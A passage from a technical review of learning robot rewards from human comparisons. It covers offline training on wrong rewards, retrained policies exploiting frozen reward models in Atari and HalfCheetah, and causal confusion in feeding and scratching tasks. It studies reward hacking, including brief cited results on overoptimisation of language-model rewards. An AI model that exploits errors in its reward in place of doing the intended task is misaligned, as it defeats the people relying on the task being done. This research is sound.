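On a scale where 100 is an expert policy, the resulting policies averaged 92.8 on four Hopper and Walker2d data sets, compared with 93.6 for policies trained on the true reward. On four simulated arm tasks, they succeeded 67.6% of the time, compared with 71.0% for the true reward. Policies trained with a reward model learned from the ten comparisons alone did much worse, averaging 65.3 on the Hopper and Walker2d data sets and 31.0% on the arm tasks. Without the automatic labels, matching the true reward took roughly 50 to 100 comparisons on walking and hopping, and about 1,000 on the arm. These counts are well below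 PEBBLE's, but the offline policies had an easier start because the recordings they learned from already contained competent behaviour.

Luu and colleagues also tested a physical Sawyer arm, using five comparisons for lifting a banana and ten for opening a drawer. The arm lifted the banana in eight of ten attempts and opened the drawer in seven of ten. With the same comparisons but no automatic labels, it succeeded in five of ten attempts at each task. Ten attempts per task are too few to be confident about differences of this size.

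Small budgets were less effective in *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026). Averaged over ten simulated arm tasks, its policies succeeded 52% of the time with 50 comparisons and 78% with 500. Policies that only imitated the recordings succeeded 46% and 57% of the time, respectively. With 50 comparisons, three of five rival methods did worse than imitation. Each figure comes from the best point on a smoothed training curve, and finding that point requires measuring true success.

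PAWS learns an advantage instead of a reward, following Knox and colleagues, and uses it to score only whole segments. The policy is trained to imitate all the actions in a segment, with more weight on segments with a high total advantage. When Taranovic and colleagues scored single steps, as most methods do, success with 500 comparisons fell from 78% to between 63% and 67%. So the learned function seems to be better at ranking segments than at identifying which steps deserve credit. But the experiment favoured PAWS because each recording came from a single policy, so its quality was fairly even throughout. It also favoured PAWS because the simulated teacher judged actions by an expert policy's probabilities, which correspond to the advantages that PAWS is meant to learn.

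Both groups also tried human labels. Over seven data sets, Luu and colleagues report an average score of 75.5 with human labels and 78.6 with scripted ones, which a program generates from the true reward. The gap comes from Walker2d, where human labels lowered the score from 108.1 to 90.8 on the medium-expert data set, a mix of expert and partly trained behaviour. On the arm tasks, labels from four people outside robotics gave results within two points of those from scripted labels. On one Hopper data set, scripted labels didn't work even in large numbers, so Luu and colleagues used human labels there in their main results. Scripted labels are therefore usually, but not always, better than human ones.

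Taranovic and colleagues collected 50 comparisons per task from each of ten people. The resulting policies opened a door in up to 86% of attempts, compared with 74% for imitation and 64% for a standard offline method given the same human labels.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

A policy trained on good recordings can perform well even when its reward is bad. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) trained policies on 17 standard data sets after replacing every reward with zero or a constant. On one Hopper data set, the true reward led to a return of 1,046, the constant to 1,127 and zero to 955. The researchers kept only five of the 17 data sets for testing learned rewards, because on the others an uninformative reward worked nearly as well as the true one, or better.

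Part of the explanation is imitation. The algorithm in these tests copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those that led to more reward. If every reward is zero, it copies all the actions equally, which still produces a good policy if the recordings come from an expert.

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained policies for Hopper on wrong rewards, which were zero, random or the true reward with its sign reversed. These policies also often did better than imitation, and a few did better than policies trained on the true reward. Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism in the algorithm combined with bias in the data.

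Pessimism is standard in offline learning because the algorithm can't try an unfamiliar action to see what happens. One algorithm subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n from the value of an action that appears n times in the recordings, so an action recorded 4 times loses ten times as much as one recorded 400 times. The policy therefore tends to stay in familiar states in the long run, whatever the reward is.

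Staying in situations that the recordings cover often amounts to doing the task. In an example by Li and colleagues, an agent on a grid has to reach a key and avoid lava. Recordings that touch lava stop early, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. The algorithm treats short recordings as bad outcomes, so it learns to go to the key even if the reward is zero everywhere or reversed. Similarly, a Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so long recordings show a robot that stays up, usually while hopping forward. As with the early stops that the 2017 experiments removed, the end of an episode reveals part of the task, but here the information is in the data.

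Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as well as the true one, to see how much of a score the reward accounts for. Luu and colleagues ran this control on their own data sets. In the table below, the Hopper and Walker2d results are scores out of roughly 100, and the others are success rates in per cent.

| Data set | Zero reward | Random reward | True reward | Scripted labels | Human labels |
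|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 53.6 | 67.8 | 104.5 | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 19.4 | 47.3 | 72.6 | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 100.7 | 69.7 | 109.9 | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Open a door | 59.6 | 52.0 | 79.2 | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Open a drawer | 61.0 | 59.8 | 83.2 | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Slide a plate | 38.4 | 34.0 | 56.0 | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweep into a hole | 46.6 | 48.8 | 65.6 | 57.6 | 56.8 |

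On the medium-expert Walker2d data, a policy trained without reward information scored 100.7, while one trained on human labels scored 90.8. The gap is not much larger than the variation between runs, but there is no sign that the human labels helped. A policy trained with a reward model learned from only ten comparisons scored 103.4, just 2.7 points more than the policy trained without reward information. On the medium-expert Hopper data, by contrast, the policy trained on human labels scored twice as high as the one trained without reward information, so the learned reward must have contained something useful.

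The control also reveals harmful rewards. On all four arm tasks, the reward model trained on ten comparisons alone led to worse policies than zero reward did. Policies trained with it opened the drawer in 36% of attempts, compared with 61% for zero reward. Pessimism did not prevent this, and it did not stop a reversed reward from lowering the score on another Hopper data set to 0.6. Its protection therefore depends on the algorithm and the data.

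Tasks that imitation can't solve give stronger evidence that a learned reward is good. Shin and colleagues had recordings of a ball moving between random places in a maze, and six people used comparisons to teach it to go to one specific place. The best version of their method scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward and 30 to 35 for constant or zero rewards. The same people also taught the ball to circle an open maze anticlockwise. No recording contained a full circuit, so the information about where to go must have come from the comparisons.

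Even in these tests, pessimism keeps the policy close to the recordings, which also supply the labelled segments, so the policy has little opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors elsewhere. A high offline score is therefore weak evidence that the same reward would work for a planner or an online learner that searches more freely. Broader recordings would be a harder test of the reward. Li and colleagues point out that such recordings make a better policy possible but can also make offline learning more sensitive to errors in the reward.

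## A HalfCheetah reward that failed to train a second policy

McKinney and colleagues trained a simulated HalfCheetah policy alongside rewards learned from comparisons, then froze those rewards and used them to train new policies from scratch. The longer they had trained the first policy, the better it ran, but the worse the new policies did. Choosing a reward by how well the first policy ran would therefore have meant choosing one that trained new policies poorly.

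### Frozen rewards in Atari

Ibarz and colleagues had run an earlier version of this retraining test on nine Atari games. Their reward models could use up to 6,800 comparisons, nearly ten times the limit for a 2017 robot task. For each game, they froze the reward model from their most successful run and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps.

New agents trained with a frozen reward model did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained while the model was still changing, even though a model that has already learned from all the labels should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents scored much worse. Predicted return rose dramatically in these three games while the game score fell, so the agents were exploiting errors in the reward model.

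A researcher could easily miss such errors. For Montezuma's Revenge, for example, Ibarz and colleagues also plotted learned reward against true reward, and the two agreed well with synthetic labels. But the plot used play from a fully trained agent, so it covered only the situations that agent reached.

Policies kept exploiting the learned reward only when it was frozen. During online training, the score sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels, but the drops were temporary because new comparisons corrected the reward model. The 2018 paper covers this test in about half a page and does not investigate what makes these failures more or less likely.

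### Training the first policy for longer

McKinney and colleagues varied only how much training the first policy received, keeping the number of comparisons fixed at 2,000. A program compared 50-step segments, choosing between them with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for the true reward. The reward model was a single network with two layers of 256 units. The policy trained as in PEBBLE, with soft actor-critic and rescored experience, but without the early exploration.

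The researchers used a version of HalfCheetah that also reports the robot's horizontal position, so the reward model had all the information it needed to reproduce the true reward. Missing information therefore can't explain the failures.

The comparisons came in 50 rounds of about 40. The policy trained for one million steps in the shortest runs, or about 20,000 between rounds, and for eight million in the longest, or about 160,000 between rounds. When the policy trains longer between rounds, fewer of the compared clips are likely to show it stumbling.

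For each training length, the researchers learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each, giving 50 retrained policies. The new policies used the same algorithm, settings and simulated body as the first policy, and differed only in their random starting point. This is about the least demanding way to reuse a reward, so a reward that fails here is unlikely to work with a different algorithm or robot.

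More training raised the first policy's true return but lowered that of the retrained policies. Soft actor-critic can be unstable, but instability alone doesn't explain the trend, because the retrained policies used the same settings throughout. Five policies trained on the same reward share its flaws, so the 50 policies at each training length provide only ten independent tests of reward learning, all on one robot.

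The HalfCheetah results include only true return, so they don't show how the retrained policies failed. If predicted return was high, the policies were exploiting the reward model, as the Atari agents did, and labelling the exploitative behaviour would help. If it was low, the policies never found the behaviour that the reward model scored highly, and they would need better guidance early in training. McKinney and colleagues say it is unclear whether their failures and the Atari ones are the same phenomenon.

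### Too few clips of a beginner

The proposed cause is that the labelled segments covered too narrow a range of behaviour. In an example run with eight million training steps, the segments clustered at high true reward, while in a run with one million steps they were spread much more evenly from low to high reward. McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that the reward model in the longer run overfits to good behaviour and gives poor guidance to a policy that starts with random movements.

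Suppose that 1,800 of the 2,000 comparisons show one gallop against another. These teach the reward model which strides are slightly faster, leaving only 200 to teach it that pushing off the ground is better than kicking the air while lying upside down. The first policy learned to start running from an earlier reward model, when clips of clumsy movement made up most of the data. A new policy has only the final reward model, and it starts with clumsy movement, for which that model has the fewest relevant labels.

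The failures suggest that a network trained mostly on fast running can't be relied on to extrapolate to a robot that can barely move, even though HalfCheetah's true reward is simple.

The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of example data sets. McKinney and colleagues did not test it directly, which would have meant replacing some of the gallops in the eight-million-step data with clumsy behaviour, keeping the total at 2,000 comparisons and checking whether retraining improved.

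Some later results fit the explanation. *Position* (2026), which argues that robot reward models need examples of bad behaviour, tested three such models on videos of real robots failing. All three gave increasing reward as the videos went on, even during the failures. *Position* attributes this to a lack of failures in the training data.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests nearly the opposite coverage. In its robot tasks, the reward model was frozen when random exploration ended, so it was trained only on unskilled behaviour. Policies trained on frozen models matched those trained on the true reward in five of seven tasks, including HalfCheetah, Reacher and Ant, although in one Ant run the policy exploited the model's errors. These reward models learned from recorded rewards, which contain much more information than comparisons, so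 the result doesn't show that 2,000 comparisons of unskilled behaviour would be enough.

Another way to broaden coverage is to collect clips from several policies at once. *PB²* trains a group of policies, pushes each one towards states that a classifier can distinguish from those the others visit, and asks people to compare clips from across the group.

### False rewards in an unvisited room

McKinney and colleagues also built a small grid world, 20 by 20 cells, in which they could inspect the reward of every state. A wall with a doorway two cells wide divides the grid into an inside half and an outside half, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. The reward model learned from 2,500 synthetic comparisons of 30-step segments, but the first policy usually stayed inside, so few of the segments showed the outside.

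For the retraining test, the researchers directly calculated a near-optimal policy for the frozen reward, so unlucky exploration couldn't cause the new policy to fail.

With a single reward network, some retrained policies did substantially better than the first policy, but almost as many did substantially worse and got close to zero reward. The network had given falsely high rewards to some cells that the data barely covered. If one of these cells scored higher than every well-covered cell, the new policy could get more predicted return by moving to that cell and staying there.

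A test with 20 random seeds used an ensemble of five networks and averaged their normalised outputs. Every retrained policy did at least as well as the corresponding first policy. The ensemble made almost no difference to the first policies, so a researcher who measured only those would have missed its benefit.

Averaging helps because the networks overrate different cells. Suppose there are 100 unvisited cells, each network's scores for them vary randomly around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the best visited cell scores 2. One network's highest score for an unvisited cell will be about 2.5, so a policy trained on that network alone would go there. If the errors are independent, averaging five networks reduces the standard deviation to 0.45 and the highest score for an unvisited cell to about 1.1, so the policy stays in the visited cells.

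Independent errors are plausible in this grid because each network receives every cell as a separate input, with no information about which cells are close together. Its score for an unvisited cell therefore depends heavily on its random starting weights. A robot's reward model receives joint angles and speeds, so the members of an ensemble are more likely to share errors. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found such shared errors in language models, where ensembles reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it. In robot planning, Bakshi and Bose found that a cautious ensemble helped on only some tasks. McKinney and colleagues used a single reward network for HalfCheetah, so they did not test whether an ensemble would have fixed the failures there.

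They also looked for the effect of training length in a simpler grid, a room of 10 by 10 cells with a reward in one corner. Longer training did not noticeably harm the retrained policies, which did slightly better than the first ones. After 400,000 steps, however, the learned reward began to diverge from the true one, according to a distance measure that ignores scale and other differences that don't affect the best policy. The researchers suggest that in such a small world the first policy either finds the best route or fails to explore at all, so a gradual decline is unlikely.

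### When the reward can be thrown away

An engineer who wants one policy for one robot can keep the policy and delete the reward. McKinney and colleagues accept this, but argue that the method should then be called a "preference-based policy learning technique", in which the reward is only an aid to training. On this view, the 2017 backflip shows that human comparisons can train a policy, but not that 900 of them produced a usable description of a backflip.

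The distinction may matter little when labels are quick to collect. At 2017 labelling speeds, 2,000 comparisons take about two to three hours, so a team that changes its algorithm could collect new ones. Collecting new comparisons is harder on a physical robot because online training is risky, and needing them defeats the purpose of sharing a learned reward with another team.

Efforts to save labels may make rewards less reusable. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends mainly comparing examples of the current policy's behaviour, because comparisons of other behaviour may improve the reward model overall but do little to help train the policy. This is sensible advice for getting a good first policy from few labels, but once that policy is competent, following the advice means labelling even fewer of the states that a new policy will start in.

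Researchers seldom find out whether a learned reward can train a second policy, because they usually measure only the first. For example, *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) reports how well drones flew with policies trained alongside the reward, but not whether the finished reward could train another policy.

Evidence is mixed on whether a learned reward transfers to a different body. In *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), a reward learned from Hopper comparisons trained a Walker2d policy that scored only a few points lower than one trained with Walker2d comparisons. However, that policy learned offline, and on one Walker2d data set a policy could score about 100 with no reward information. *PrefO2O* (2026) compared several methods of transferring preferences between tasks, and all did worse when the new task involved a different body.

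### Repeating the test on repaired rewards

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, repeated the retraining test on rewards that were only partly learned. Their method uses comparisons to learn a correction to a flawed hand-written reward. They froze the corrected rewards and trained new policies from different random starting points in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-glucose management. The new policies were near-optimal in all three.

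The hand-written part probably helps, because it gives an untrained policy some guidance even in states that no comparison covers. But when the researchers trained the policies for longer than they had while learning the correction, the pandemic policy improved and the glucose policy got worse after substantially more training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training a new policy for as many steps as were used to repair the reward. This is practical advice, but a reward that needs it is reliable only up to a certain amount of optimisation.

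Another way to avoid the problem is to keep updating the reward. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) found that policies on physical robots improved more when the reward model kept learning from their latest attempts than when it stayed fixed, given equal amounts of data and policy training. Its reward model estimates the probability of success instead of learning from comparisons, but the finding agrees with the Atari result.

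Updating the reward doesn't by itself make it work for an untrained policy, because the latest attempts it learns from come from an increasingly skilled one. One option is to restart the policy from time to time. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this on language models over several rounds of new feedback and retraining. Returning to the original model at each round was robust, though it limited how far the policy could be optimised. Policies that started each round in other ways often failed to recover from early exploitation of the reward. With a robot, each restart would also supply new clips of clumsy movement to label, but the early training would have to be repeated.

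## Accurate rewards that taught the wrong movement: reaching, feeding and scratching

A reward model can order every comparison correctly and still train a robot to move to the wrong place. Suppose a robot has to bring a spoon to a person's mouth. Let x be the spoon's position in metres along a line through the person's head, with the mouth at x = 0, negative values on the robot's side and positive values towards the back of the head. The true reward is −|x|, which is highest at the mouth. In every labelled clip, the spoon is still on the robot's side, so x < 0.

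The reward r(x) = x fits these clips perfectly, because it equals the true reward, −|x|, whenever x is negative. A spoon 30 cm short of the mouth gets −0.3 under either reward. More comparisons of the same kind can't distinguish the two rewards, and held-out accuracy would be 100%. The rewards differ only past the mouth. When the spoon is 30 cm past it, the true reward is −0.3 and the learned reward is +0.3, so a policy trained on r(x) = x pushes the spoon as far behind the head as the arm can reach.

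Tien, He and colleagues looked for such errors in simulated robot arms in *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They call it causal confusion when a reward model relies on something that accompanies good behaviour in the labelled clips but doesn't make it good. The expanded version, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), reports that optimising such a reward generally drives the policy away from the labelled behaviour, to states with high predicted reward but low true reward.

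McKinney and colleagues suspected that their HalfCheetah rewards failed because too few of the labelled clips showed unskilled movement. But the rewards in the arm experiments also failed, even though those experiments used recordings of every skill level, from random flailing to expert movement.

### Reaching, feeding and scratching

One of the three tasks was Reacher, the target-reaching arm from the 2017 experiments. The other two come from Assistive Gym, a simulator of robots that help people with everyday care. One robot carries food on a spoon to a person's mouth, and another scratches an itch on a person's arm. *Assistive VR Gym* (2020), which reuses the simulator's definitions of success, counts feeding as successful if at least 75% of the food particles end up in the mouth, and scratching as successful if the robot makes at least 25 scratching motions near the itch.

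For each task, Tien and colleagues trained a policy on the true reward, then recorded it with a 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% chance that any given action was random. A program then compared every pair of recordings by true return, without mistakes. Sets of 40, 120 and 324 recordings gave 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons.

These data sets contain less information than their sizes suggest. Someone could rank 40 recordings with at most 177 comparisons by inserting them one at a time into a sorted list, halving the possible positions with each comparison. The other 603 answers follow from the ranking. Ranking 324 recordings takes at most 2,405 comparisons, so by this measure even the largest set is only slightly larger than the sets of about 2,000 comparisons used in other robot experiments. However, each answer here was correct and covered a whole episode instead of a second or two.

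The reward model was a network with layers of 128 and 64 units. Tien and colleagues measured its accuracy on 1,770 held-out comparisons from 60 separate recordings, then used the learned reward to train a new policy for a million steps. The table gives the results with 52,326 training comparisons, averaged over three runs. The last two columns show the scores under the learned reward for the policy trained on it and the policy trained on the true reward.

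| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | Predicted return, learned-reward policy | Predicted return, true-reward policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The scratching reward ordered about 93% of unseen comparisons correctly, but the robot trained on it almost never scratched. In a fourth task, landing a simulated spacecraft, the learned reward also had a high held-out accuracy of 0.943, but the policy trained on it had a true return of −747, compared with 179 for a policy trained on the true reward.

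### Was the policy's training at fault?

The last two columns of the table show whether the learned reward was wrong or reinforcement learning failed to find the behaviour it favours. In Reacher, the learned reward gives 45.0 to the policy that misses the target and only 3.4 to the one that usually hits it. If the only problem had been short or unstable training, the bad policy would probably have had the lower predicted return. It had the higher one in all three tasks, so training did find behaviour that the learned reward favours, and the reward was wrong. The same algorithms, run for the same million steps, also solved the tasks when they trained on the true reward.

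Tien and colleagues also applied this check to HalfCheetah, where the result depended on the amount of data. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward scored the policy trained on it at 1,608 and the much faster policy trained on the true reward at 1,101, so it favored the worse policy, as the arm rewards had. With 7,140 comparisons, the two scores were almost equal. With 52,326, the learned reward ranked the policies correctly, scoring the true-reward policy at 816 and the policy trained on the learned reward at only 191. The latter policy's true return was 1,237 out of a possible 3,447 or so. The failure was therefore in reinforcement learning, and more tuning or longer training might have fixed it.

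They attribute the better rewards to the task being simple. HalfCheetah's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model receives as an input. Much of the encouraging evidence about learned rewards comes from running and hopping tasks like this one, so it may have little bearing on feeding someone.

### What the rewards had picked up

Tien and colleagues examined what a reward model had learned by calculating, at every step of an episode, how much its output would change if each input rose slightly. The learned Reacher reward rose slightly with joint speed. The true reward doesn't depend on joint speed, but in the recordings fast movement happened to coincide with high reward slightly more often than not.

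A test can miss a small error of this kind even when the error largely determines what the policy learns. Suppose the reward model adds 0.02 for each unit of joint speed, and speeds in the recordings stay below 5. The error is then at most 0.1 per step and rarely changes which recording ranks higher. But an arm that spins at a speed of 100 gains 2 per step from this error, far more than it could lose by missing the target. The trained arm did spin, at speeds absent from the reward model's training data.

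The feeding reward had nearly the same flaw as the toy example. It kept rising along one axis as the spoon moved into, past and behind the person's head, when it should have started to fall at the mouth. With other feeding policies, the robot learned to touch any part of the person, including the head and torso. Contact predicts success well in the recordings, because a successful robot touches the mouth lightly and a failed one may not touch the person at all. Another robot learned to spill the food in front of the person.

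### Irrelevant inputs and wrong labels

Reacher's true reward does not depend on several of the inputs, including joint speed. Removing such inputs generally improved the policies. It did not help with feeding, because the main error there involved the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the true reward uses.

In the 2022 experiments, Tien and colleagues replaced the inputs with a few hand-designed features that directly matched the true reward. They fitted a weighted sum of these features to 2,000 comparisons, and policies trained on it succeeded in 99.7% of feeding attempts and 90.7% of scratching attempts. When they added the raw inputs back, the learned rewards got worse, even though the model had strictly more information. Two thousand comparisons are evidently plenty for choosing a few weights, but someone first has to identify the features that matter, and a neural network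 was supposed to make that unnecessary. The comparisons were also easy, because the two recordings in each were at least 60 places apart in a ranking of 120.

Larger networks can fit the labelled behaviour better but other behaviour worse. Tien and colleagues measured this using EPIC distance, the difference between two rewards on a chosen set of states. On the labelled recordings, a network with three layers of 256 units was slightly closer to the true reward than the standard network (0.210 against 0.233), but it was farther away on the states that policies reached in training (0.707 against 0.598).

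Labelling errors had a similar effect. A simulated teacher that sampled its answers from the Bradley–Terry probabilities got about 3% of the comparisons wrong, and the resulting policies did far worse than with perfect labels. Held-out accuracy did not reveal this, because it was at least as high as with perfect labels. Some models with a validation accuracy of 0.995 led to worse policies than models with 0.985 that had learned from less data. For feeding, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the labelled recordings than the one learned from perfect labels, but farther from it on the states that the policies visited.

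Noise and irrelevant inputs each made the other more harmful, perhaps because a flexible network can use an irrelevant input to fit a wrong answer. People make many more mistakes than this teacher, as the crowd-sourced HalfCheetah labels showed.

### Food that the model couldn't see

A person judging a feeding robot looks at the food, which the robot's sensors may not track. Tien and colleagues removed the information about food from the inputs, while the simulated teacher still judged by the true reward. The success rate fell from 0.973 to 0.040. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

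The 0.973 is well above the 0.603 in the table, apparently because this experiment used a larger network. Feeding with 52,326 comparisons was the only case where larger networks kept improving the policy. So the feeding failure could be fixed if the reward model had the right inputs, a very large set of error-free comparisons and enough capacity.

A policy that couldn't observe the food still succeeded in 99% of attempts when it trained on the true reward. It could learn to hold the spoon level because spilling lowered its reward, even though it never saw a spill. The reward model gets no such signal and has to predict which recording was preferred from its inputs alone. When two recordings differ mainly in spilled food, which those inputs leave out, it attributes the preference to whatever else differed. Here it gave weight to a joint angle and two components of the robot's action, none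 of which affect the true reward, and too much weight to the distance between spoon and mouth.

Hidden causes are hard to avoid on a physical robot, because a person's preferences may depend on a patient's discomfort or the temperature of the soup. In this experiment, at least, the reward model needed more information than the policy did.

### A motion that depends on several conditions

In the scratching task, Tien and colleagues gave the reward model perfect labels, all the relevant inputs and no irrelevant ones. They also tried larger data sets and larger networks. None of this produced a policy that scratched the itch.

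The simulator counts a scratch only if the tool touches the target, the point of contact has moved more than a minimum distance since the last contact, and the force stays below a limit. Moving the tool sideways therefore helps during gentle contact but not in the air. The reward model received the current and previous positions and forces, so it could in principle have learned this, but its response to each input stayed nearly constant throughout an episode, as if sideways movement had the same value everywhere. The robot hovered near the arm without scratching.

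Performance improved drastically once the researchers added a single input, "scratched", which indicates whether the robot has just completed a valid scratch. A network has trouble learning what counts as a valid scratch from comparisons of whole episodes, because each answer covers hundreds of moments. How close the robot gets to the arm predicts most of the answers, and a network can learn this from a single distance.

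### More recordings of the same kind

Feeding success rose with more data, from 0.057 with 780 comparisons to 0.437 with 7,140 and 0.603 with 52,326. Scratching success rose only from 0.000 to 0.013. Reacher success rose from 0.040 to 0.100, but its true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. Held-out accuracy rose in all three tasks.

The larger sets came from the same source as the small one, a trained policy mixed with random actions. They contain more examples of arms that reach or miss the target, but none of an arm whirling at full speed. Similarly, a thousand more clips from the robot's side of the mouth would not rule out r(x) = x. When the teacher made mistakes, a larger data set could lead to a worse policy. The share of wrong labels was about the same in the medium and large sets, so the large set contained more of them.

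### A penalty for straying, and new labels

Tien and colleagues tried penalising the policy for leaving the labelled data, but performance got worse. They trained a second network to distinguish the labelled behaviour from the behaviour of policies trained on the learned reward, then subtracted its estimate of the difference, multiplied by a weight between 0.01 and 10, from the reward. Like the learned reward, this network was fixed before the policy trained, and the policy exploited its errors too. Tien and colleagues still think another form of penalty could work.

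Collecting comparisons online, as the policy trains, is a more natural remedy, since nearly all of these rewards were learned from fixed recordings. A single comparison in which a person prefers a spoon at the mouth to a spoon behind the head is enough to rule out r(x) = x, and the person could make it as soon as the policy overshot. Results on Reacher offer some support. In 2017, 700 online comparisons trained a policy nearly as good as one trained on the true reward, whereas 52,326 offline comparisons produced a policy that spun the arm. The experiments also differed in clip length and algorithm, but the contrast is consistent with the poor results Christiano and colleagues got when they gathered every label at the start.

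A preliminary test by Tien and colleagues suggests the opposite. They started with a reward and a policy learned from fixed recordings. In each round, they recorded ten episodes of the current policy, compared these with each other and with all the earlier recordings, and then continued training both the reward and the policy. Even if they began with only 40 recordings, the first round would have added 445 comparisons. After 50 rounds, the reward's test error was very low, but the policy still performed poorly.

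They did not establish why. Perhaps it is harder to fix a reward and a policy that have already gone wrong than to train both from scratch with a steady supply of labels. The test is a short appendix to a long study, so I would give more weight to the 2017 results on whether online labels help with Reacher.

Neither result gives much hope of fixing the reward model whose inputs left out the food, because no label can train a network to respond to information it doesn't receive.

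### Ranking recordings to expose a false goal

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) presents six small grid worlds built around such coincidences. In three of them, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms when the agent stops. In most of the recordings, the agent walks straight to the goal and stays there, so calm water coincides with success, and a reward model may learn to reward calm water. An agent trained on that reward can earn it by stopping anywhere.

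Their method, IMPEC, sorts recordings much as described above. It picks the recording whose rank would give the most information about the reward network's weights, collects comparisons until it has found that recording's place in a ranked list, and derives the remaining comparisons from the list. With 300 comparisons in a world with lava to avoid, its policies had an average return of 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary training on random pairs. IMPEC's average was higher in all six worlds, but with five runs per world, only one of the differences was clear-cut. Two standard ways of choosing informative pairs were often no better than random choice.

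The averages obscure the fact that each run learned either the real goal or the false one. In a separate set of 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and ordinary training six times, so a researcher who trains only one reward could easily see a success and miss the problem. Ordinary training needed 1,500 comparisons, five times as many as IMPEC, to become as consistent. Chen and colleagues kept labelling errors rare and warn that IMPEC may be sensitive to them, because one wrong answer during sorting can produce many wrong derived comparisons.

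### Asking people for reasons

When two features always occur together, comparisons alone can't show which one a person cares about. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated arm that had to pick up the larger of two cubes. In the training comparisons the larger cube was always red. An ordinary reward model ordered 98% of similar comparisons correctly, but only 54% after the researchers swapped the colours. A version that learned from camera images fell from 83% to 17%, well below chance, so it had mostly learned to prefer red.

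Their remedy attaches a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the reward network represents clips. Training then makes the network predict the choice from the part of the representation along that direction, and penalises any difference in reward that comes from the rest. The researchers trained the network on both picking and a placing task in which the larger cube was blue, so the same reason applied in both tasks but the larger cube's colour differed. Accuracy on colour-swapped picking rose to 82%, and was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons had a reason.

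Additional comparisons also helped more when they came with reasons. As the number of comparisons per task rose from 200 to 2,000, accuracy on swapped colours increased from 73% to 91% for the model trained with reasons, and from 57% to 69% for an ordinary model trained on the same two tasks. In another set of arm tasks, Hwang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between accuracy on shifted comparisons and the success of the resulting policies. However, all the reasons came from a program that knew the true reward, and people may give vague reasons or leave out the one that matters.

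In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot use demonstrations to choose its questions. Someone who demonstrates how to carry a mug of coffee may keep it away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. The robot detects which features the teacher handled consistently and keeps its estimates for those. It assumes nothing about the neglected features, asks for comparisons between movements that differ in them, and explains to the person answering which features to look at. In simulation, the corrected starting estimates beat standard active learning by up to 30.8% when questions were few. In a user study, both the estimates and the explanations improved the learned rewards.

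This approach suits the coffee mug because the reward is a weighted sum of features from a list the robot starts with, and that list includes distance to the person. The approach would not have identified what counts as a scratch. If the list contained the spoon's signed position x but not its distance from the mouth, no weight could make the reward peak at x = 0.

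## Drone acrobatics learned from 1,000 human comparisons

In *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences* (2025), Merk, Geles and colleagues taught a small drone to fly continuous powerloops, which are full vertical circles with the drone upside down at the top. One person compared simulator clips until there were 1,000 usable answers, and the finished policy then flew a real drone without further training. Unlike the feeding and scratching rewards, this one was learned from online comparisons.

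### Learning a loop in the simulator

The policy receives the drone's position, velocity, orientation and rotation speed, plus its own previous command, and outputs a total thrust and three rotation rates. It trains for 30 million steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a close relative of TRPO. Before anyone labels a clip, the drone explores for novelty, as PEBBLE's robots do.

Each clip lasts 1.25 seconds, so 1,000 pairs contain about 42 minutes of footage. If a simulated step lasts a fiftieth of a second, the interval between commands on the real drone, the policy trains on about 167 hours of flight, and the person saw less than half a percent of it.

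Merk and colleagues also wrote a reward by hand, to serve as the true reward in experiments with synthetic labels:

reward = 0.5 × speed along the circle − 3 × distance from the circle's plane − small penalties for jerky commands.

### Disagreement as a reason to explore

The reward model is an ensemble of five networks. The 2017 system used disagreement within its ensemble only to choose which pairs to show people. Merk and colleagues also use this disagreement to fit the reward and train the policy.

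For each step of a clip, they take the mean of the five predictions and their standard deviation. Adding up the means gives the clip's predicted reward μ, and adding up the squared standard deviations gives its variance σ². The probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is then

P(A ≻ B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

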